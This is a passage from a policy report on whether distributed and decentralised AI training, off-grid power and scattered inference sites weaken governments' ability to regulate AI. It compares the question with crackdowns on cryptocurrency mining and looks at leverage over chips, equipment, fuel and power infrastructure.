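Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt design would put a data centre near each of the 23 underused gas plants described earlier and link the sites with 4,800 kilometres of new fibre-optic cable. Together, the data centres would train a 72-trillion-parameter model in about 100 days, using 100 times as much computing as it took to train Grok 4.

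Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI estimates that size at 1.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), extrapolating from much smaller runs. The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens, so it would need about 1.8 million steps, each taking 4.8 seconds.

The time for one exchange depends on the length of the cable and the amount of data. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, and each parameter takes up 16 bits:

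(4,800 km × 5 microseconds) + (72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second) ≈ 0.22 seconds

Even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges, the run would take less than five days longer than at a single site. A link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the large transatlantic cable MAREA, would cost about $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. The total of $410 million is less than half of 1 per cent of the $90 billion cost of building the data centres. The lost time would cost more than the network, at about $700 million in idle chips and buildings.

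The design spreads out the sites, but one company would control all 23, so a national government would still be dealing with a single company. Even the smallest site, at 300 megawatts, would cost about $7 billion to build and equip. If a local utility refused to connect a site, the company would lose only a few per cent of its capacity. Cutting off a site during training could do more damage, because the other sites would have to wait until the operator removed it from the run.

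Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses and to spread a training run widely only when they need more than about 10 gigawatts. Long links can fail, distributed training needs more complicated software, and cables that cross state lines need many permits. A future training method might also need faster communication than is possible between distant sites. When Epoch AI published the design in 2025, it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. Plans for GW Ranch and several other projects have since exceeded that. On-site gas plants may keep computing concentrated, because a developer who can generate several gigawatts in one place has less need to link distant sites.

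### Training with fewer exchanges

Owners who can't lay their own fibre have to exchange much less data. The best-known way to do so is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. It then reports how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange, and the sites average these movements:

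average movement = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (shared parameters at the last exchange − site's parameters now)

After each round of local training, the sites average their changes to the model. They use the average to update the shared model, carrying over part of the updates from earlier rounds, and each site starts the next round from the updated model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can take up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

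Sites can also compress the data they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run over the internet in which each contributor sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its changes to the model, each rounded to two bits. This made each exchange 146 times smaller. Each contributor also kept a record of what it had left out and added most of that to the next round.

Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years if the sites exchanged full gradients at every step. By the same calculation, it would take a little over a year with Covenant's compression and its 30 local steps between exchanges.

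DiLoCo becomes less efficient as sites multiply. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, the requirements would be:

| Sites | Computing needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 64 | 2.3 times |
| 512 | 3.4 times |
| 10,000 | about 6 times |

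Cheap power at scattered sites can't make up for such losses. In the earlier worked example, free electricity would cut the cost of computing by 9 per cent, but a training run that needed 1.5 times as much computing would cost 50 per cent more.

Newer results suggest that the loss at eight sites may be smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 5-billion-parameter model trained on chips divided into eight groups averaged 69.8 per cent on a set of language tests, compared with 70.1 per cent for a model trained in the usual way. However, a small difference in test scores can hide a larger one in efficiency. In a separate experiment, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Both models are much smaller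 than the leading ones.

The new method also lets sites work without waiting for each other. A central coordinator collects whichever updates are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. If a group fails, the others continue, and when it returns it copies the current model from one of them. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight groups, the chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that could also drop failed machines.

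An authority that cut the power to one of eight such sites would therefore slow the training but not stop it. Targeting the coordinator or the company running it would have more effect.

Sites can also join for only part of the day. In another experiment, four groups trained a model continuously and up to twelve more joined them at intervals, imitating a day-night cycle. With all twelve extra groups, the run finished in 62 per cent of the usual time, using the same total computing. Solar sites with small batteries could take part this way if their owners could afford to leave the chips idle at night.

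### How far behind internet training is

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest runs in data centres. Internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year, and the largest data-centre runs fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, so the catch-up time would be:

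ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI estimates that internet training would take five and a half years to catch up, which would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, it would catch up around the end of 2030 or in 2031. Epoch AI doubts that it will, because the organisers would have to gather an enormous number of chips.

The runs of 2026 support that doubt. A common estimate of the computing used in training is six operations per parameter per token:

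| Run | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience, 2025 | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Node0, September 2025 | Pluralis | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B, May 2026 | Pluralis | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
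| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | Pluralis | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 |

If training runs had grown twentyfold in the year after Consilience, one would have used about 6 × 10^24 operations. Covenant-72B was only 1.6 times as large as Consilience, and the later Pluralis runs were much smaller. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the September run as a test of its new system, so a larger run may follow. Prime Intellect, which pioneered training over the internet, trained its later INTELLECT-3 model in a conventional central cluster.

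The quality of models trained over the internet has improved faster than their size. Covenant-72B answered 67 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Consilience got 24 per cent, about the same as guessing. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, got 66 per cent. The best model trained over the internet is therefore about as good as what a large company could make three years earlier.

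### Who takes part

Lidin and colleagues let anyone with suitable equipment join the Covenant run without approval, and at least 70 contributors did, though no more than 20 could add to the model at once. Each contributor was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so 20 contributors with the minimum would have had 160 chips, equivalent to roughly 400 H100s. Colossus 2 has nearly 3,000 times that computing capacity.

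Small power sources suit contributors of this size. Eight B200s with cooling draw about 22 kilowatts, which two of TeslaWatt's solar units could supply continuously. But the chips and their share of a server rack would cost about $330,000, so few households could take part. The contributors' internet connections were fast enough to keep the chips working 94.5 per cent of the time, with about 70 seconds spent exchanging results after every 20 minutes of training.

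Pluralis has tried using home equipment, with more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards in its Node0 run, according to Snewin in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Most of these cards can't hold a whole model, so each held a few layers and passed intermediate results to the next. At 100 megabits per second, one pass through the model would have taken about three minutes, but Pluralis cut this to about two seconds by compressing the data 100-fold. Machines often dropped out, and some managed to exchange updates with only a tenth of their partners. The run did about 1/290 as much computing as Covenant's.

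Jake Brukhman, whose firm invests in such networks, is much more optimistic. In Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), he argues that they can use cheap or stranded energy wherever people live, on devices their owners have already bought. He also argues that nobody can seize a network of millions of machines. Node0 shows that home devices can contribute, but they have achieved little so far.

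The existing networks also have central points that an authority could target. Covenant's contributors exchanged updates through storage run by the American company Cloudflare, and a validator decided whose updates to accept. Node0 had an "authorizer" that admitted machines to the run. A court could order Cloudflare to close the accounts, though the organisers might find another supplier, perhaps abroad.

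Epoch AI thinks AI training over the internet could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger before it runs out of willing contributors. The low end is based on Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, it performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for a GPT-4-sized training run in 100 days if its machines had been suited to AI training. The high end is based on the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about as much as a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Bitcoin pays its contributors, so a training network would probably have to pay them too to grow that large.

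### Running finished models

Small sites are better suited to running finished models than to training them. A site with its own copy of a model can answer a request without communicating with other sites, and sending text takes little bandwidth. If the site loses power, software can send its customers' requests to another site.

Running a trained model takes much less power than training it. Epoch AI's figures imply that training Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters, took about 5 × 10^25 operations, which would occupy a ten-megawatt site for more than four months. At one byte per parameter, the finished model would fit in the memory of 25 H100s. Running it might take 32, to leave some working memory, and these would draw about 42 kilowatts. Three of TeslaWatt's solar units could supply that.

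Reinforcement learning, an increasingly important stage of training, also consists largely of running the model. The model attempts many tasks, and the trainer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts, which took four times as much computing as adjusting the model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes generating attempts on Apple computers in people's homes. Each computer downloads the latest parameters and sends back its attempts, without needing data from the others.

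An authority overseeing how people use AI can therefore rely even less on the power supply than one overseeing training. A service running a thousand copies of a Behemoth-sized model would need about 42 megawatts, so it would be hard to hide in one place. But someone who wanted help with a cyberattack might need only one copy, at a site that draws about as much power as 35 homes.

That person would first need the model's parameters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every copy. They suggest keeping the parameters of dangerous models in a few closely guarded data centres. This is no longer possible once a developer has published the parameters, and the authority then has to act against the users or their chips.

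### How much harder would regulation be?

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate two developments that people often confuse. In "distributed" training, one organisation coordinates many sites, as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. In "decentralised" training, many owners contribute machines and no central organisation is in charge. They expect distributed training to strengthen the largest companies by letting them keep growing when no single place has enough electricity.

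Decentralised training worries them more. If a network had no central coordinator, its machines could find new partners whenever one failed, so no single shutdown order would stop it. No training network worked this way when they wrote, but several start-ups were trying to build one.

Both kinds of training could also help a developer evade a compute threshold. The developer could divide a large run between several cloud companies, each of which would see only a job below the threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", after "structuring", the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Cloud companies might notice the parts communicating, but only if they shared information about their customers. The communication can also be hard to detect. The machines training INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, and its developer could have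 varied the timing to hide the pattern.

Kryś and colleagues also see benefits. Jointly owned models could reduce the power of a few AI companies, and hospitals or other holders of private data could help train a model without handing the data over. They still expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead, because a large company can adopt any method that works for volunteers. Google's 2026 experiments support this. The largest gap is in money. By mid-2025, the leading decentralised training start-ups had raised about $145 million in total, about as much as the biggest American technology companies were expected to spend on computing every two hours in 2026.

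Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents a calmer view. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough computing for the most advanced models, even across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud companies who rents large amounts of computing. Transformer adds that anyone linking secret sites would have to lay a lot of fibre, which is also easy to notice.

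The point about ownership still holds, but the one about fibre has weakened. Existing connections between data centres can provide the links Google used, and Covenant's contributors used ordinary internet connections. Transformer itself warns that reinforcement learning could make dispersed training easier. For now, regulators benefit more from the difficulty of obtaining enough chips than from the difficulty of connecting them.

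### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend that an international agreement on AI focus on chips rather than on buildings or their electricity. They imagine a government that has promised not to conduct a large training run but secretly divides 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and need only about 6 megawatts, which is close to the size at which satellite searches may start to fail. Even if spreading them out raised the cost by 30 per cent, a determined government could afford it.

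Such a government wouldn't need unusual power plants. By one estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so the government could hide a site inside one of them. Off-grid power would keep the secret sites out of a utility's records, but it would matter less than having the chips.

Electricity also becomes a worse guide over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, and that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third. If both trends continued for three years, a training run that now takes 120 megawatts would take about one:

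120 megawatts ÷ (1.6 × 3)^3 ≈ 1.1 megawatts

Better training methods would also make chips harder to track, since the same training run would need only about 3,700 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000. But fewer than 20 factories make the essential components of AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip there, count the chips at declared data centres and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might report their own location by timing signals exchanged with servers in known places, but their makers would first have to stop owners from tampering with the chips.

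This approach would miss chips that smugglers had already moved or that owners failed to declare. It would also be hard to extend to consumer graphics cards like those in Node0, because inspectors would have to monitor equipment in people's homes. Scher and Thiergart think informers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to gather large numbers of such cards. They would also monitor data centre construction, which they think might be enough for a government regulating companies within its own borders.

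Inspectors could also restrict what known chips do by limiting their connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The group could still answer text requests, but it would exchange updates too slowly to join a large training run efficiently. The limit would have to be strict, since Covenant's contributors trained a 72-billion-parameter model with upload speeds of about 110 megabits per second.

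## What happened when governments tried to stop cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest real-world test of whether governments can restrict computers that run on almost any source of electricity. Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers, and the first miner to find a number that meets the Bitcoin software's requirements earns a reward. A miner's income therefore depends on how many guesses its machines make. Analysts measure the rate of guessing, called the hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

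Electricity makes up more than 80 per cent of miners' day-to-day cash costs, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Miners therefore go where power is cheap, often to remote places that produce more electricity than the local grid can carry away.

### China's ban

China's share of the world's mining hashrate fell from more than 75 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, according to Cambridge figures in Fortune (2021). *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) points out that this decline came before the government's crackdown in June 2021, so the crackdown did not cause it.

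In Sichuan, 26 large mining sites had to close. Industry analysts told Fortune that more than 70 per cent of China's mining capacity went offline in a single week in June. A blanket national ban followed in September, according to Forkast (2022).

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) recorded no mining in China in July and August. In September it recorded 30.5 EH/s, enough to make China the world's second-largest mining country. Miners are unlikely to have found or built hidden sites for so many machines in a month. The Centre thinks it more likely that many Chinese miners kept mining through the summer while disguising their location.

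| Date | China's share of world hashrate | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | over 75% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Luxor |
| Late 2025 | 15–20% | CryptoQuant |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Luxor |

Luxor, a mining services company, publishes its estimates through Hashrate Index. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives the mid-2026 figure, and Cryptonewz (2025) reports the figure from CryptoQuant, a data company.

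China's share of the Bitcoin network's hashrate fell from 21.1 per cent in January 2022 to 12.2 per cent in mid-2026, but its own hashrate nearly tripled, to about 115 EH/s. Its power use grew much less, because newer machines do more work with the same electricity. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports a preliminary Cambridge estimate that the whole network was using 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025. If Chinese machines are about as efficient as the average, they draw roughly 2.3 gigawatts five years after the ban, enough to run about 1.8 million H100s.

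Enforcement has continued. In December 2025, Chinese authorities shut down cryptocurrency mines in Xinjiang, and about 13 per cent of the country's mining capacity went offline, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). Philpot thinks most of the operators moved their machines instead of giving up.

### How analysts locate the machines

Most miners join a pool, a service that combines their guesses and shares the rewards to give each miner a steadier income. The pool's server sends work to the machines and receives their results, so the pool's operator can see each miner's internet address. Everyone else on the network sees only the pool's server, which may be in another country.

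Cambridge based its map on totals supplied by four pools. Miners can make their traffic appear to come from elsewhere by using a virtual private network or another proxy. Cambridge's map for January 2022 showed Germany with 3.1 per cent of world hashrate and Ireland with 2 per cent, although its researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. They think this distortion is usually moderate, because a distant proxy delays miners' results and can make them lose rewards. Miners may accept that loss in a sudden crackdown, so the zero for the summer of 2021 is the least reliable figure in the series.

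Cambridge has not updated the map since January 2022, and its 2025 survey of mining companies received no data from China. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that Luxor combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and use of the firmware that controls them. Outsiders can't check how Luxor weights these sources, and a change from Cambridge's estimate to Luxor's may partly reflect their different methods.

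Machine sales are separate evidence of mining in China. Canaan, one of the largest makers of mining machines, earned 30.3 per cent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 per cent in 2022, according to Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. A source told Reuters that the share passed 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Some buyers may have sent their machines abroad, but such an increase is hard to explain without a lot of mining inside China.

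### Kazakhstan cuts the power

Many Chinese miners moved to neighbouring Kazakhstan, where they mostly bought power from the national grid. The country's share of world hashrate rose from 8.8 per cent in June 2021 to 18.1 per cent in August, according to Fortune (2021). The grid could not supply them all, and by November the mining company Xive had closed a site in the south, where power was short. Its founder said other miners were leaving for Russia and the United States.

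The government then interrupted mining in two ways within a month. On 5 January 2022, during violent protests over fuel prices, Kazakhstan's largest telecom company shut down the internet, apparently on the president's orders. Mining machines earn nothing when they can't reach the network. The world's hashrate fell by about 12 per cent within hours, according to an analyst quoted by Fortune (2022). Cambridge estimated the country's share that month at 13.2 per cent, so the shutdown probably stopped most of its mining.

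The second method was to cut the power. Kazakhstan's state grid operator, KEGOC, told miners that it would cut off their electricity from 24 to 31 January, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). A blackout hit the country and two of its neighbours on 25 January. The head of a miners' association denied that mining had caused it and told Neftegaz.RU that KEGOC had stopped supplying miners as early as 17 January.

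Political connections gave mines little protection once the grid was failing. bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* reports that KEGOC restricted even mines run by relatives of people in power. The government also raised taxes on mining, rationed electricity and pursued unregistered miners. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan's hashrate was about 15 EH/s, down from a peak of 27 in October 2021, while the world total had grown about fivefold since the start of 2022. Mining survived there as a small, regulated industry with 1.6 per cent of world hashrate.

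### Iran's licences and subsidies

Iran legalised mining in 2019 for companies with a licence, but charged them far more for electricity than households paid. Miners could keep using subsidised power if they stayed hidden, which gave them a reason not to get a licence. In May 2021, during blackouts, President Hassan Rouhani halted all mining until late September and said that about 85 per cent of it was unlicensed.

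Cambridge estimated that Iran still had 3.1 per cent of the world's hashrate that August, in the middle of the halt. The share fell to 0.12 per cent in January 2022, when Iran had again told licensed miners to stop for the winter. Some of the fall may be due to miners hiding their location.

Mining later recovered, partly because the state found it useful. Philpot describes a state-linked industry that turned subsidised energy into bitcoin to get around sanctions. Iran's hashrate had reached about 9 EH/s by early 2026, but fell to about 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes in late February damaged energy infrastructure and the grid began emergency power cuts. The war therefore did more to stop Iranian mining than the government's restrictions had.

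Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, yet its hashrate rose by about a fifth between March and June. Luxor's specialist on the country says the state itself does most of the mining, with power the national grid can't use, while cracking down on private miners who draw on the residential grid.

### How much private power mattered

Much of China's lost mining went abroad. China's hashrate fell by about two-fifths, from roughly 69 EH/s in April 2021 to 40 in January 2022, assuming the whole network was about as large in April 2021 as it had been that January. From January 2021 to January 2022, American hashrate rose from 16 EH/s to 71. The ban did not reduce mining worldwide for long, and by February 2022 the world total had reached a record 248 EH/s.

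Private power helped some of the miners who stayed. Cambridge lists off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites as two of the main ways they avoided detection, but gives no figure for how many used them. Its 2025 survey found that 26 per cent of mining companies used some off-grid power, but that it supplied only 8.1 per cent of the electricity. Underground Chinese miners, who were not in the survey, had a stronger reason to leave the grid and may use much more off-grid power.

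Miners still needed someone willing to sell them power. Xinjiang produces cheap electricity that it can't send to other provinces, and miners told Reuters that this surplus was encouraging new projects. A power station that would otherwise waste part of its output gains by selling it to a miner, and the local government may gain too. The electricity supplier there knows about the mine and has a reason to keep quiet, whether or not the public grid carries the power.

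In 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had abused his power in part by helping a mining company get subsidies and electricity. His case suggests that a mine large enough to show up in a city's electricity records could run for years if a senior official protected it.

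Comparing Xinjiang with Kazakhstan supports the view that willingness to enforce restrictions mattered more than the source of the power. Kazakhstan's grid operator, KEGOC, was short of electricity and cut miners off within days. Suppliers in Xinjiang had too much electricity, and covert mining grew there.

### Who owns the machines and runs the pools

In Bitcoin's first years, anyone could mine with a home computer. Miners switched to graphics chips in 2010, and in 2013 to chips that can only do Bitcoin's calculation. These were so much faster that home computers became useless for mining, which turned into an industry of large, specialised sites. People still had electricity at home, but few could afford enough of the new machines to compete.

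By June 2024 the 49 companies in Cambridge's survey had 48 per cent of the world's hashrate. The supply of machines was far more concentrated. Measured by hashrate, Bitmain had made 82 per cent of these companies' machines, MicroBT 15 per cent and Canaan 2.1 per cent. All three manufacturers began in China.

Pools are concentrated too. In the second half of 2024, four of them handled 78 per cent of the network's hashrate:

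| Pool | Share of hashrate |
|---|---|
| Foundry | 35.8% |
| Antpool | 19.5% |
| ViaBTC | 13.5% |
| F2Pool | 9.4% |

The true concentration is probably higher, because some apparently separate pools rely on another pool to assemble their blocks. A pool chooses which payments go into the blocks its members mine, and Cambridge cites evidence that pools have used this power to censor payments. But a pool doesn't own its members' machines, and miners can switch pools almost instantly. Newer software also lets miners choose the payments themselves. Pools therefore have much less power over miners than a cloud company has over the customers who rent its AI chips.

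Mining ended up with a few dominant suppliers and a fairly small group of large companies, even though cheap power should have spread ownership more in mining than it could in AI. In the earlier worked example, electricity is only about 9 per cent of the cost of AI computing.

### From mining to AI

Mining suits scattered power because each machine works alone, exchanging only small amounts of data with its pool, and an interruption costs little beyond the lost income. Mining buildings are also simple. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, cites an estimate by the investment firm CoinShares that mining infrastructure costs $0.7 to $1 million per megawatt, compared with $8 to $15 million for AI. Chinese miners could therefore move their machines abroad within months, while the owner of an AI data centre would wait years for a suitable new building. The user of an AI data centre can move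 much faster by renting chips in another country.

Taxes and electricity tariffs, like Québec's special tariff, work much better against miners than against AI companies. In mid-2026 a miner earned a little over $30 a day for each petahash per second (a thousandth of an exahash per second), or about $65 per megawatt-hour at the network's average efficiency. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, or between $1,100 and $1,400 per megawatt-hour. An extra $50 per megawatt-hour would drive most miners away but would barely affect a profitable AI company.

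This difference in earnings is also leading the two industries to use different locations. CoinShares expects competition from AI to push miners towards cheaper, more intermittent power. The mining company Marathon already uses containerised sites of about 10 megawatts that suit such power. AI companies are taking over some of the miners' sites with strong grid connections, although only about 10 per cent of the miners in Cambridge's latest survey had given any of their power to AI. Mining machines can't do AI work, so the AI companies have to bring their own chips, better cooling and faster networks.

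Hidden mining is therefore a poor guide to whether someone could hide a large training run, which needs expensive chips with fast links between them. It is a better guide to whether someone could hide the running of finished models, because small sites can do that independently. If a government banned a published model, many users might move abroad and others might continue at home wherever a local supplier would sell them power, as happened when China banned mining.

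An internet shutdown would stop a data centre from serving customers as quickly as it stopped Kazakhstan's miners, but it would not stop a training run inside one building. Cutting the data centre's network cables would have the same effect.

China did not restrict the supply of mining machines, although supply looks like the strongest point of control for AI. Three companies founded in China made over 99 per cent of the equipment in Cambridge's survey, yet one of them, Canaan, kept selling to Chinese buyers after the ban. Even a complete halt to sales would have worked slowly. Miners in the survey expected to retire machines providing about 11 per cent of their hashrate in the second half of 2024. At that rate, half of a fleet would still be running after three years, and miners who couldn't buy replacements would probably keep their old machines longer.

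## What foreign governments can do: withholding equipment and attacking power supplies

A foreign government can stop selling the equipment or fuel that a site needs, or it can attack the site, but it can't order another country's utility to disconnect a data centre. Generating power on site protects a data centre from attacks on the public grid, but it makes the site depend on new foreign suppliers and often puts the power plant beside the computers.

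### Who supplies the panels, turbines and fuel

China dominates the supply of equipment for solar sites. The International Energy Agency puts China's share of every stage of solar panel manufacturing above 80 per cent, and Chinese factories make more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, shipped over half of the world's solar inverters in 2024, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

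In October 2025 China announced that exporters would need licences to sell some lithium-ion batteries, battery materials and battery-making machines abroad. In November, after a trade truce with the United States, it suspended the rules for a year. They would have done little to stop a solar-powered data centre, because the only batteries they covered were those that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram. The lithium iron phosphate batteries common at solar sites store around 200 or less. The rules on materials would have done more harm to foreign companies trying to make batteries without China.

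A full embargo would be more serious, but an AI company could probably afford the higher prices. By the earlier estimate, the panels and batteries for a 100-megawatt site cost an established company about $105 per megawatt-hour. If an embargo doubled that cost, computing would cost about 16 per cent more, and the company would probably choose gas instead.

Most large gas turbines come from GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says these makers had orders stretching past 2028, so a project that ordered a turbine in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. The three governments are allies and have little reason to withhold turbines from each other, but they do withhold them from Russia under sanctions that followed its 2022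 invasion of Ukraine.

China has some influence over turbines too. Their blades need a heat-resistant coating that contains yttrium. Almost all yttrium comes from China, which has required export licences for the metal since April 2025.

Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's capacity to enrich uranium. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed waivers until 2028, because its reactor operators could not replace the supply at once. Russia responded that November by restricting exports to the United States until the end of 2025, though it licensed some shipments. The more highly enriched fuel that many advanced reactors need has even fewer suppliers.

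An embargo on equipment mostly prevents new sites from opening, while an embargo on fuel can eventually shut down existing ones.

| What the owner buys | Main sources | Effect on a running site if supplies stop |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | China | Output falls by about half a per cent a year as the panels age |
| Batteries | China | Little until they wear out, after about 13 years |
| Large gas turbines | United States, Germany, Japan | Major parts wear out after about three years of constant use |
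| Reactor fuel | Russia, China, France and Urenco | A light-water reactor stops after a year or two |
| AI chips | Several countries, with most manufacturing in Taiwan | The chips keep working but become outdated |

Reactor owners can prepare for a fuel embargo by stockpiling fuel. A 300-megawatt light-water reactor uses only about six to eight tonnes of uranium fuel a year, so several years' supply takes up little space. A gas plant can't easily store even a few weeks' fuel on site. But American gas plants usually burn American gas, which a foreign government can't cut off without attacking the pipeline.

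### Radios in Chinese inverters

An equipment maker may keep some control over its equipment after the sale if it can access it remotely. Inverters often connect to the internet so that their makers can monitor them and update their software.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who took apart Chinese inverters had found communication devices that the product documents did not mention. It cited two people familiar with the work. Over the previous nine months, the experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A hidden radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall and switch off the equipment or change its settings.

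The Reuters report relied largely on its two sources, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. It gave no evidence that anyone had used one for sabotage. The US Department of Energy said that such functions might not be malicious but that buyers needed to know about them. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

A dispute in November 2024 is better evidence that manufacturers can disable equipment from abroad. Inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere during the dispute, which was between Deye and its American distributor, Sol-Ark. The motive was apparently commercial, and the shutdown did not require a hidden radio. The same month, Lithuania passed a law to block Chinese companies' remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations.

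An off-grid data centre can reduce this risk by keeping its inverters off the internet and checking them for radios. If someone disables them anyway, the site has no grid to fall back on.

### Why the chips matter more

Few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC almost always makes the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds the processor data quickly enough. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory in one unit. The most advanced factories print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

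Generating power on site doesn't ease these chokepoints, because an off-grid data centre needs the same chips as any other. A developer that can't get a large turbine can use gas engines, fuel cells, solar panels or old jet engines, but no chipmaker can replace an ASML machine with several older ones and make leading chips at a comparable cost.

The United States already uses this position. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China. Governments can also loosen these controls. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

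Koopmanschap and Barten think that an international agreement could, as a last resort, halt the production of new AI chips, because so few factories would have to stop. They also think it is infeasible today to make leading chips in secret factories. But a halt would not affect chips already in use. Epoch AI attributes about 3.4 million of these chips to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

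### One substation or many plants

Military force works even against an owner who has already bought all the equipment they need. An attacker who wants to cut off electricity gains most by hitting equipment that many power stations and customers share.

On 20 November 2026 Russia struck the Western Ukrainian substation, which carries power from two nuclear and two thermal power stations and electricity imported from the European Union. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine* reports that the night's strikes on the grid forced Ukraine's nuclear plants to reduce their output. Russia could therefore reduce the supply of nuclear power without hitting a reactor. The damage to the substation may have been limited, though. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who heads a Ukrainian energy research centre, told the newspaper that he saw no significant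 effect at that point.

The same attack gives a rough idea of what it costs to hit many plants instead of one. Ukraine's air force counted 404 attack drones and said it had brought down 380, so at most 24 got through, or about one in 17. If an attacker needs 17 drones for each hit:

- one substation that supplies ten small data centres takes 17 drones
- ten separate power plants take 170 drones
- Epoch AI's hypothetical training network of 23 sites takes 391 drones, slightly fewer than Russia launched that night

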